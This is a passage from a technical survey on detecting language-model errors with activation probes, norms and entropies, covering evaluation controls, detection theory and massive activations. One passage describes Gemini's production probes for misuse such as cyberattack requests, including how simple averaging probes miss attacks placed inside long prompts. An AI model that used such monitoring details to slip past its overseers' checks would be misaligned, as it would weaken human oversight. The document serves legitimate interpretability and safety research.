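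Different methods can find very different directions that all separate the classes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applied a difference of means, a form of LDA and logistic regression to a model given conflicting instructions. All three separated the classes cleanly, but the average absolute cosine between the difference-of-means and LDA directions was 0.022, little more than the roughly 0.013 expected of random directions in a space that large. Probe weights can also be less stable than a difference of means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) estimated directions separately from two halves of a dataset. For one model given English text, the cosine between the two estimates was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for logistic regression weights, although the study had not chosen the layer or penalty to make the weights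 stable.

### Which layer and which token

Linear probes began as a way to study image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

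Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to truth and falsehood in language models in 2023 with SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). They had language models read true and false statements, and trained a classifier to predict from the hidden states which were true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so SAPLMA isn't a linear probe, though people often mention the two together. Azaria and Mitchell tried hidden states from five of the language model's 32 layers, from the 16th to the last, and trained on five topics at a time to test on a sixth. The classifier may not need its extra layers, because in Lee and colleagues' supplied-answer tests, a small neural network and a logistic probe at the same layer never differed by more than 0.002 in AUROC.

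Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used the model's own answers and compared probes at different tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token has little to do with whether the answer is right. They therefore had a language model pick out the exact answer, "Hartford", and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at that answer, choosing the layer on validation data. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC was 0.71 at the last generated token, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the exact answer.

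Using only the exact answer tokens also improved a hand-designed statistic. The lowest raw score among the generated tokens had an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the exact answer alone. Comparing a probe at the answer token with the whole-response statistic would have made the probe's advantage look twice as large as it was. Orgad and colleagues also found that probes often failed to generalize to tasks requiring different skills.

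No layer is best for every model. In Lee and colleagues' tests of three models on three datasets, the best layer ranged from 12 to 18. Using the best layer in each case gave an average of 0.952, compared with 0.941 for always using the middle layer and 0.918 for always using the last. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at every layer for each of several token positions. On a dataset about movies, using Mistral's best position for Llama or Qwen lowered AUROC by about 7 points.

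### How many labeled errors a probe needs

Errors can be expensive to label, and some kinds are rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes work with only one to ten positive examples (examples of what the probe should detect). Their probes detected spam and dishonest answers, not factual errors. They compared balanced training sets with sets that also included every available negative example, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. For the linear probes, they weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as a negative.

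The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty among the five best probe types, probably because they show how much hidden states vary when there is nothing to detect. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was below 0.01. Adding spam examples written by another language model also helped, about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but generating ten or twenty times as many reduced performance.

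These results may be optimistic for error detection. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only test emails that the model classified correctly when asked. A probe for factual errors has to work on the questions the model gets wrong. Di Cicco had 14 cases in which the model repaired a failed program on its next attempt, and considered that too few to estimate any direction in 2,560 dimensions. Lee and colleagues found that a method restricted to three label-guided directions beat ordinary logistic regression with 200 or fewer labeled examples, but logistic regression was better with 500.

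*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) trained probes to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. It found that the amount of data needed depended on how many kinds of case the training set had to cover, not on how hard each kind was.

### Probes in a deployed model

Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were designed. These probes detect misuse rather than errors, but how a probe combines information across tokens matters for both.

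In one study, the simplest probe averaged a linear score over all the tokens in a prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks placed inside very long prompts, where averaging dilutes a few suspicious tokens among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high score by accident. One such design missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44 per cent of harmless long prompts.

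The design Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts. This probe isn't linear, because a small neural network transforms each hidden state before scoring, and learned weights set how much each token counts within a window. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. A cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and a language model checks the uncertain ones, reduced error further. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty margins were wide.

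A model can also produce slightly different hidden states when it is deployed on a different computing setup. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across such setups and found the differences harmless when the probes read hidden states from the prompt.

### Controls

A high AUROC on held-out examples can be misleading, most often because the data was split badly. If a model answers each question four times and a researcher splits the answers at random, most questions will appear in both the training and test sets. The probe can then score well by memorizing which questions the model gets wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that such leakage inflated results in earlier versions of the work, and it now keeps all material from one question on the same side of the split. Lee and colleagues balance their folds by label, which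 does not by itself keep the answers to one question together.

Choosing the layer by its test score also inflates results. Nested cross-validation prevents this by using only the training set to make every choice. For each of the 50 splits, Di Cicco divided the training tasks into five parts, used them to select a layer and a value of *C*, refitted the probe, and scored the held-out test tasks once. The procedure chose layer 30 in only 16 splits, so several layers were about equally good. When Lee and colleagues switched to a stricter nested procedure, their results changed by at most 0.010.

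Shuffling the training labels checks the whole procedure. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes them at random and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. A probe trained this way should score about 0.5, and in Lee and colleagues' version it scored 0.500. A higher score would suggest a leak. But this check can't catch a probe that detects the wrong thing. If wrong answers were always longer, a probe could succeed by measuring length, and shuffling would still lower its score to 0.5.

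Shuffling labels more selectively can test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from different positions in a model's written reasoning, whose success rates differ. Its control shuffles labels only among states from the same position, so the control probe can still learn each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so position alone can't explain their performance.

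A direct way to check whether a probe relies on length or wording is to predict errors from those features alone. In Di Cicco's data, prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then used a linear fit to subtract the part of each coordinate predicted by prompt length, and a probe on the remainder still reached 0.842. This removes only linear effects, and prompt length is only one sign of a hard task. To check wording, the social-attribution study trains a classifier on sequences of three to five characters. A wording check is most important on benchmarks that supply the answers, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word-comparison score had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.98.

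Kirin shows how much these baselines can change the interpretation. It studies Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning on logic questions predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on a further 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. To rule out question difficulty, Kirin also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 such pairs. A language model fine-tuned on the same visible text also did about as well as the probe, which means that much of the information was in the text and not only in the hidden states.

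### Readable information and used information

Even if a probe passes all these checks, it shows only that an outside classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. In the two-coordinate example, a probe could detect errors with an AUROC of 0.88 even if neither coordinate affected any later layer.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the hidden state and watching the model's behavior. Kirin tried pushing hidden states along directions derived from probes, as well as several other interventions, but none improved the model's answers. Lee and colleagues had more success with the mean shift. Adding or subtracting it at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B moved the model's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions by 0.058 over the range they tried. The direction of the logistic weights had a much weaker effect, with scores staying between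 0.325 and 0.330. That fits the distinction between the direction in which states move and the direction a probe can best read, but it is one experiment on one model and one dataset.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a negative result shows only that the property wasn't linearly readable at the chosen layer and token. The information might be at another layer or token, or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. With few labeled examples, training may also have missed it.

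## Theory: why a linear signal can leave norms and entropies unchanged

Suppose a network's hidden states have four coordinates, and the state is (3, 1, 1, 1) for a correct answer and (1, 3, 1, 1) for a wrong one. Both vectors have norm √12, or about 3.46. Their coordinate entropy is also the same, 1.21 bits, because in each vector one coordinate holds three quarters of the squared length and the others hold a twelfth each. But the first coordinate minus the second is 2 for the correct answer and −2 for the wrong one, so a linear probe with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) separates them.

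Noise doesn't break this tie as long as it affects all coordinates alike. If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate, the norms vary from answer to answer but have the same distribution for wrong and correct answers. The norm therefore still has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the subtraction has an AUROC of 0.98.

### Swaps, rotations and sign flips

Swapping the first two coordinates turns the cloud of correct answers into the cloud of wrong ones without changing the norm or the coordinate entropy. More generally, if a transformation *g* leaves a statistic *T* unchanged, so that *T(g(h)) = T(h)* for every hidden state *h*, and *g* turns the distribution of correct states into the distribution of error states, then *T* has the same distribution for both. A random error is then as likely to score above a random correct case as below it, so the AUROC is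 exactly 0.5. Reversing the score or collecting more examples doesn't change this.

Rotations and reflections don't change the norm, so the condition is easy to meet for the norm. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the two class averages have the same length, some reflection swaps the classes, however far apart the averages are.

The argument also applies to the hidden score, effective rank and Chain-of-Embedding, which use more than one vector. These statistics depend only on lengths, distances and angles, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. If errors differed from correct answers only by such a common rotation, these scores would also have an AUROC of 0.5.

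As in the Paris and Berlin example, output entropy is the same for a confident right answer and an equally confident wrong one. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities differs, since it is 2.2 for (0.9, 0.1) and −2.2 for (0.1, 0.9). This logarithm is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final, rescaled hidden state, so a linear probe could compute it. But that probe would only distinguish Paris from Berlin, and wouldn't detect errors on questions with other answers. Detecting errors across questions requires a direction that correlates with being wrong whatever the answer is, and we can't tell from symmetry whether models have one.

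Real data are never exactly symmetric, so activation statistics should be weak predictors rather than useless ones. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), for example, probes could distinguish information covered in one training stage from information covered in another. Hidden states for information from the later stage had larger norms at some positions, but probes still worked on data balanced to remove such differences.

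The norm also depends on the coordinate system, whereas a linear probe can give the same scores in a new one if its weights are adjusted. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models always produce the same output scores, then, under mild conditions, an affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns the final hidden states of one into those of the other. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing the output weights that read it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The vectors (3, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 1), which have equal norms, become (30, 1, 1, 1) and (10, 3, 1, 1), with norms of about 30 and 10.5, so the norm now separates them. A probe with weights (0.1, −1, 0, 0) gives the same scores as before, 2 and −2. A penalty on the probe's weights weakens this advantage because it favors some coordinate systems over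 others. The proof covers only the last hidden state, which the output weights read directly.

### A short shift in 4,096 dimensions

Even when an error changes the norm, the change may be too small to detect. The calculations from here on are illustrative and assume hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. Correct states have mean zero, and errors shift the mean by a vector of length 2. This separation of 2 standard deviations makes detection slightly easier for the probe than it would be in practice, since Lee and colleagues measured separations of 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations along the mean shift.

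The best linear score is the component of the hidden state along the shift. Errors score 2 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and

*AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92*

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two noisy scores. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, prove that for normal classes with the same covariance no classifier of any kind can beat this figure.

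The norm combines the noise from all 4,096 coordinates. A vector of pure noise has a length of about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The shift is nearly at right angles to most of that noise, so it raises the typical length only to √(64² + 2²), or 64.03. For a shift of length *r* in *d* dimensions, the squared norm has

*AUROC ≈ Φ( r² / √(4d + 4r²) )*

| Length of mean shift | Best linear score | Squared norm |
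|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 13.6 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A shift of length 13.6 is only as detectable from the norm as a shift of length 2 is from the linear score. The length needed for the norm to match grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions *d*, because a shift of length *r* adds *r²* to the squared norm, while noise makes the squared norm fluctuate by about √(2d).

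Replacing the norm with another statistic that doesn't use the shift's direction wouldn't help much. Li and Neykov (2026), in *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations*, restate a classical result that no test given a single vector can reliably detect shifts much shorter than the fourth root of *d* when the shift could point in any direction. The squared norm reaches this limit when the noise has the same variance in every direction. The probe can detect shorter shifts because it uses a learned estimate of the shift's direction.

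Many unlabeled vectors together can reveal that direction. In a balanced mixture of correct and error states, the variance along the shift is 2 instead of 1, so with enough data the shift can be identified as the direction of greatest variance. Hai and Li used this idea to build a label-free index of how strongly variance concentrates in one direction. On real models, the index had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with probe performance, because other sources of variation were much larger than the signal.

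### When the norm acts as a probe

The norm can do much better if hidden states are not centered on zero. Suppose both classes share a large average vector *m*, and errors shift away from it by δ. Noise at right angles to *m* barely changes the length, for the same reason that a short shift barely changed it before. The norm is then nearly equal to the component of the hidden state along *m*, plus a constant. In other words, it is a linear probe whose direction nobody trained, and if θ is the angle between δ and *m*, then

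*AUROC ≈ Φ( r cos θ / √2 )*

With an *m* of length 640 and a shift of length 2, the norm has an AUROC of 0.92 if the shift points along *m*, 0.76 if it lies at 60 degrees to *m*, and 0.50 if it lies at right angles. If the shift points the opposite way, the AUROC is 0.08, so the user also has to guess the sign correctly. If the average *m* has a length of only 64, about the length of the noise, a shift along *m* still gives 0.88.

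A shift unrelated to *m* would be nearly orthogonal to it, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If the norm detects errors well, that would therefore suggest that errors shift hidden states along their mean or change their spread. Some evidence suggests that information in real models often lies outside the norm. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) finds that variation in hidden states is mostly directional, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes using only the norm performed close to chance.

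### Equal averages, different spread

A linear probe can also miss a signal that the norm detects. Suppose correct and error states both average zero, but each coordinate has variance 1 for correct answers and 1.1 for errors. Along any direction, both classes are symmetric around zero, so every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. The difference in variance is too small to notice in one coordinate but adds up over 4,096 of them, so the typical lengths are 64 and 67.1, again with standard deviations of about 0.7, and the norm has an AUROC of 0.999.

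*LEACE* (2023) proves a general version of this. If the class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one, for any convex loss, including the logistic loss that logistic regression minimizes. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction depends only on the average hidden state, which is the same for both classes. Conversely, if a constant is the best linear predictor under the logistic loss, the class averages must be equal. So with unlimited data, logistic regression finds a signal exactly when the class averages differ.

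AUROC is not a convex loss, and when distributions are skewed it can be well above chance even if correct answers and errors have the same average score. Suppose that along some direction correct answers score −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise, while errors score 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen error outscores a randomly chosen correct answer 81 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.81. Logistic regression on that score alone would give it a weight of zero and fail to separate errors from correct answers.

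A probe that also uses squares and products of coordinates can detect differences in spread. Lee and Kondor show that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only families of probes with finitely many coefficients that stay the same under every affine change of coordinates. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds all quadratic formulas, including the squared norm. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients to learn, whereas the norm has none. Lee and Kondor's restricted quadratic probe has far fewer coefficients and beat linear probes by 17 to 20 AUROC points on a task about agreement between tokens.

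Convincing cases of equal averages in real hidden states are harder to find. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) compares sentences with and without hate speech, whose average states are nearly equal. It attributes 93 to 94 per cent of the statistical divergence between the two classes to differences in their covariances. But it estimates the covariances in 50 dimensions from 100 sentences per class, and by a rough calculation, sampling noise alone would give a similar percentage for two samples from the same class. The difference was also inconsistent across models.

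### What it costs to learn the direction

The linear score has an AUROC of 0.92 when the direction of the shift is known, but a probe has to estimate that direction from labels. With *n* labeled examples, half of them errors, the difference of means has an estimation error of variance 4/*n* in every coordinate. Over all coordinates, this adds 4*d*/*n* to the squared length of the estimate. With 100 labels, the error adds 164, while the squared length of the true shift is 4, so the estimated direction is almost entirely noise.

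Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derive the resulting rate of misclassification. Converted to AUROC for even noise, their formula becomes

*AUROC ≈ Φ( r² / √(2(r² + 4d/n)) )*

With a shift of length 2, this gives 0.59 for 100 labels, 0.73 for 1,000 and 0.88 for 10,000. Statisticians call the problem noise accumulation. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes how it can make a classifier based on class averages no better than random guessing.

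Even so, the probe needs few labels to overtake the norm when there is no large common average. With ten labels, the probe averages 0.53, compared with 0.51 for the norm. The comparison reverses if the shift happens to lie along a large common average. The norm then reaches 0.92 without any labels, and the probe still hasn't caught up after 10,000, so a guess about the shift's direction can be more useful than a large labeled dataset, but only if the guess is good.

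LDA also estimates the covariance, which lowers AUROC further. Wang and Jiang find that this multiplies the number inside Φ by √(1 − *d*/*n*). With 10,000 labels, AUROC falls from 0.88 for the difference of means to 0.82 for LDA, and with 5,000 labels it falls from 0.85 to 0.67. Estimating the covariance has no benefit in this setting because the noise has the same variance in every coordinate and there are no correlations to correct.

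### Uneven noise

Lee and colleagues note that the noise in real hidden states is very uneven, so the best linear direction differs from the mean shift, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measures this difference for 150 probes. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the patterns nearly matched the mean shifts. Some of the difference is probably estimation error, since the weights also varied with the training questions.

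Now suppose the variance is uneven, with 100 directions having variance 21 and the other 3,996 having variance 0.5, which leaves the total variance almost unchanged. The mean shift still has length 2 and lies along one of the low-variance directions.

| Detector | Even noise | Uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear score | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Squared norm | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means, 1,000 labels | 0.73 | 0.58 |
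| Probe with known covariance, 1,000 labels | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The signal is now easier to detect if its direction is known, because there is less noise along it. But the difference of means does much worse, because it picks up large estimation errors from the 100 noisy directions. A probe that accounts for the covariance can give those directions little weight. If the shift lay in one of the noisy directions instead, even the best linear score would reach only 0.62.

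The noisy directions also make the norm a worse detector. *Minimax estimation of functionals in sparse vector model with correlated observations* (2024) and Li and Neykov both show that the shift needed for detection, when its direction is unknown, scales with the fourth root of the sum of the squared variances. In this example, the noisy directions raise that scale from 8 to 14.6. Rescaling the hidden states to even out the noise across directions, which might be possible with unlabeled data, would raise the norm's AUROC only to about 0.52.

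In practice, a probe has to rely on an estimate of the covariance, and a poor estimate can make it less accurate. When Lee and colleagues rescaled hidden states to equalize their variances before logistic regression, average AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute the drop to the low-variance directions, where rescaling amplifies noise.

### When a probe's failure is informative

Hai and Li work out when a probe's failure is evidence that there is no linear signal, and when the study was simply too small to find one. They studied probes for demographic information, such as whether a sentence mentions a man or a woman. In their model, only a fraction α of the texts carry a marker, and the rest are neutral. The separation *s* is the distance between the two marked groups along the best direction, in standard deviations. The highest possible AUROC is

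*α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1−α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2*

The terms correspond to pairs in which both texts, one or neither has a marker. With *s* = 2, the maximum falls from 0.92 when every text has a marker to 0.74 when half do and 0.55 when a tenth do. The same dilution would affect error detection if only some answers left a trace of being right or wrong.

A score with no information will also miss 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

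*√( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) )*

for *n₊* errors and *n₋* correct cases in the test set. Suppose a researcher accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real signal. With 100 balanced test cases, the detector's true AUROC must then be at least 0.64. With 1,000 it must be about 0.55. For *s* = 2, that means at least 29 per cent of the texts must carry a marker in the smaller test and 9 per cent in the larger one. Below these limits, Hai and Li recommend reporting the study as underpowered instead of calling the signal absent.

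The limits assume the best possible direction, so trained probes need a higher fraction of marked texts, 2 to 2.5 times higher on synthetic data. In the earlier illustration with even noise, a probe trained on 100 labels had an AUROC of 0.59, although the best linear score reached 0.92. Testing that probe on another 100 cases would give a significant result less than half the time, so a researcher could easily conclude that a strong signal didn't exist.

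Hai and Li tested the theory on six language models and four demographic attributes. When every sentence had a marker, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000. When 30 per cent of 300 sentences had one, the AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. Across a range of fractions, the median prediction error was 0.015. The estimated separations behind the perfect scores ran from 8 to 40, but any separation above about 4 gives an AUROC that looks perfect. A near-perfect AUROC on clean pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on mixed material. Across all the settings they compared, nonlinear probes had lower median AUROCs than the linear probe, by 0.068 for a kernel method and 0.015 for a small neural network.

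The same study found two ways to mistake noise for signal. With 300 vectors of pure noise, each with 768 coordinates, estimating the separation on the same vectors that defined the direction gave 3.24, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. Using different halves of the data for the direction and the separation reduced this to 0.50. Cross-validation also made the AUROC of an uninformative probe vary 17 to 31 per cent more than the formula predicts, because the folds share training labels. When Hai and Li treated five re-splits of the same data as independent experiments, a test designed to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gave them 22 to 37 per cent of the time.

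The predicted AUROC curves may not hold for error detection, because demographic markers are explicit words and a model's own mistakes may leave a weaker and less uniform signal. The formula for chance variation applies to any kind of signal or detector, including a norm or an entropy, provided that the researcher fixes the score before looking at the test labels and that the test cases are independent.

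## Measurements of what drives norms and entropies inside transformers

Most of the calculations above used the same amount of noise for every coordinate. But in real hidden states, a single coordinate can be thousands of times larger than a typical one, and it then determines most of the vector's norm and coordinate entropy.

### Dominant coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this unevenness in four early language models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution is easy to separate out:

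*contribution of coordinate i = aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)*

Each model has 768 coordinates per token. Across 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, one coordinate supplied 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity in two of XLNet's late layers, and three coordinates supplied 97 per cent in GPT-2's last layer. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest share from a single coordinate was 3 per cent.

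A coordinate that is large but constant would raise every cosine by a similar amount and might not change their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top coordinates and measured how well cosines computed from the rest predicted the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, cosines from the remaining 765 coordinates explained 23 per cent of the variance in the originals. In XLNet's last layer, the figure was 3 per cent after removing a single coordinate. In these layers, a few coordinates therefore also produced most of the differences between cosines.

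The same coordinates had much less influence on the models' predictions, and they correlated strongly with token position and punctuation. Chain-of-Embedding and HalluShift both use angles between hidden states, so in layers like these they could be measuring mostly position and punctuation.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found even more extreme values in newer models. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate had a magnitude of 2,622, while the median was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

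In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mistral-7B, they can also appear at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the standard deviation of the largest activation was about 1 per cent of its average in LLaMA2-13B and about 5.5 per cent in LLaMA2-7B.

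When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero, the model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average values instead changed accuracy by 0.01 points. The model depends on these activations but seems to make almost no use of their small variations, so they are unpromising for detecting errors.

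*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced these values to one layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B, the first token looks ordinary until layer 7, where the feed-forward part suddenly increases its norm. The norm then stays nearly constant through the middle layers, and the token's vector points in almost the same direction for different inputs.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified a trigger for massive activations in six models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894 of the vector that enters the second layer's feed-forward part. In one example, that coordinate was 8.8 for the first token, while the token's other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. When they fed random vectors into the feed-forward part, moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, with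 magnitudes up to about 400, but moving it to other coordinates did not.

Mao and colleagues measure how strongly a vector concentrates on a few coordinates by subtracting its coordinate entropy from the maximum possible entropy. A very low coordinate entropy can therefore simply mean that the token has a massive activation.

### Effects on entropies and other tools

Massive activations also affect matrix entropy, which measures how evenly a text's token vectors spread over different directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measures this entropy across the layers of six models given mathematics problems, and finds that it drops in the middle layers when the first token develops massive activations.

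A single very long token vector can sharply lower matrix entropy. For example, twenty orthogonal token vectors of length 64 have the maximum entropy of 4.32 bits. If the first vector's length rises to 1,000, it holds 93 per cent of the total squared length, and the entropy falls to 0.68 bits although the other 19 vectors haven't changed. The hidden score from *LLM-Check* is less sensitive because it averages logarithms. The same change raises it by 0.27, whereas doubling the length of every vector would raise it by 1.39.

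Low attention entropy may mean that a head is inactive, not that it is attending to clear evidence for the answer. Sun and colleagues found that after massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them, known as attention sinks. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that heads frequently attend to the first token when they are inactive. Removing massive activations wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a change to training suppressed them, but the attention sinks persisted.

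Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations also distort sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting models. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers often judge it by how much of the variance it reproduces. In the middle layers of ten models, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along one direction. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction.

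This is consistent with the finding that massive activations are nearly constant. They vary little between texts at the same token, but activations differ greatly between tokens that have massive activations and tokens that don't, and Delisle and Tan pooled tokens from all positions. Leaving out the first token lowered the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, so dropping the first token isn't a general solution.

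The choice of tokens also matters when researchers apply PCA before a probe. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PCA on raw states pooled from all positions would need only one direction to cover 95 per cent of the variance, so it would discard the rest. Di Cicco's procedure is much less prone to this problem because it uses only the last prompt token and standardizes the coordinates first.

### Adding one coordinate of 1,000

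In the earlier example with equal averages, 4,096 ordinary coordinates each had a variance of 1 for correct answers and 1.1 for errors, and the norm distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.999.

Adding a coordinate with the value 1,000 raises the typical norms from 64 and 67.1 to 1,002.05 and 1,002.25. If the new coordinate is exactly 1,000 every time, it doesn't affect detection, because every squared norm rises by one million and their order stays the same. But if it varies with a standard deviation of 10, or 1 per cent, the norm also varies by about 10. The difference of 0.2 between errors and correct answers is tiny compared with that variation, so AUROC falls to 0.51.

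Standardizing the coordinates, as researchers often do before training a probe, solves this problem. The value 1,010 becomes 1, about the same size as any other coordinate, and the norm's AUROC returns to 0.999. Standardizing requires a collection of hidden states but no error labels. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend the same correction and found that it made cosines agree better with people's judgments of word similarity.

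Standardization doesn't help if errors differ by a mean shift. The table shows the norm's AUROC for both kinds of signal, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers.

| How errors differ | Ordinary coordinates only | With the large coordinate | After standardization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.999 |
| Mean shift of length 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Standardization can make a useful norm unable to distinguish errors from correct answers. In the earlier case of a shift along a large common average, the norm had an AUROC of 0.92. Subtracting the overall average puts errors and correct answers at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, so their norms have the same distribution and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

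A linear probe can still detect the mean shift, because it can give the large coordinate a weight near zero. Standardization adds no computation when the probe is in use. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects hallucinations with logistic regression on standardized states, folds the divisions into the weights, so the probe is still one weighted sum of the raw coordinates.

A large, nearly constant coordinate can make a signal harder to detect with one statistic but easier with another. In this example, it helps coordinate entropy detect errors. Without the large coordinate, coordinate entropy can't distinguish a variance of 1 from 1.1, because rescaling a vector doesn't change its entropy. Adding the large coordinate lowers the entropy from about 10.9 bits to less than 0.1, but the remaining entropy depends on the ratio of the ordinary coordinates to the large one. This ratio is slightly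 higher for errors, so coordinate entropy reaches an AUROC of about 0.99.

How often massive activations affect a detector depends on which tokens it uses. The last token of an answer may not have one, unless the token is punctuation and the model is one like Mistral-7B. An average over the whole prompt includes the first token, which can have one. If one token in twenty has the coordinate of 1,000 and the others are ordinary, that coordinate still accounts for 92 per cent of the average state's squared norm. *Grounding Probes* avoids the first token by averaging only over the response.

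### What layer normalization removes

A transformer can work with such uneven lengths because its attention and feed-forward parts read a normalized copy of the hidden state. Layer normalization computes that copy in three steps:

1. Subtract the average of the state's coordinates from each coordinate.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of the coordinates.
3. Multiply each coordinate by a learned weight and add a learned constant.

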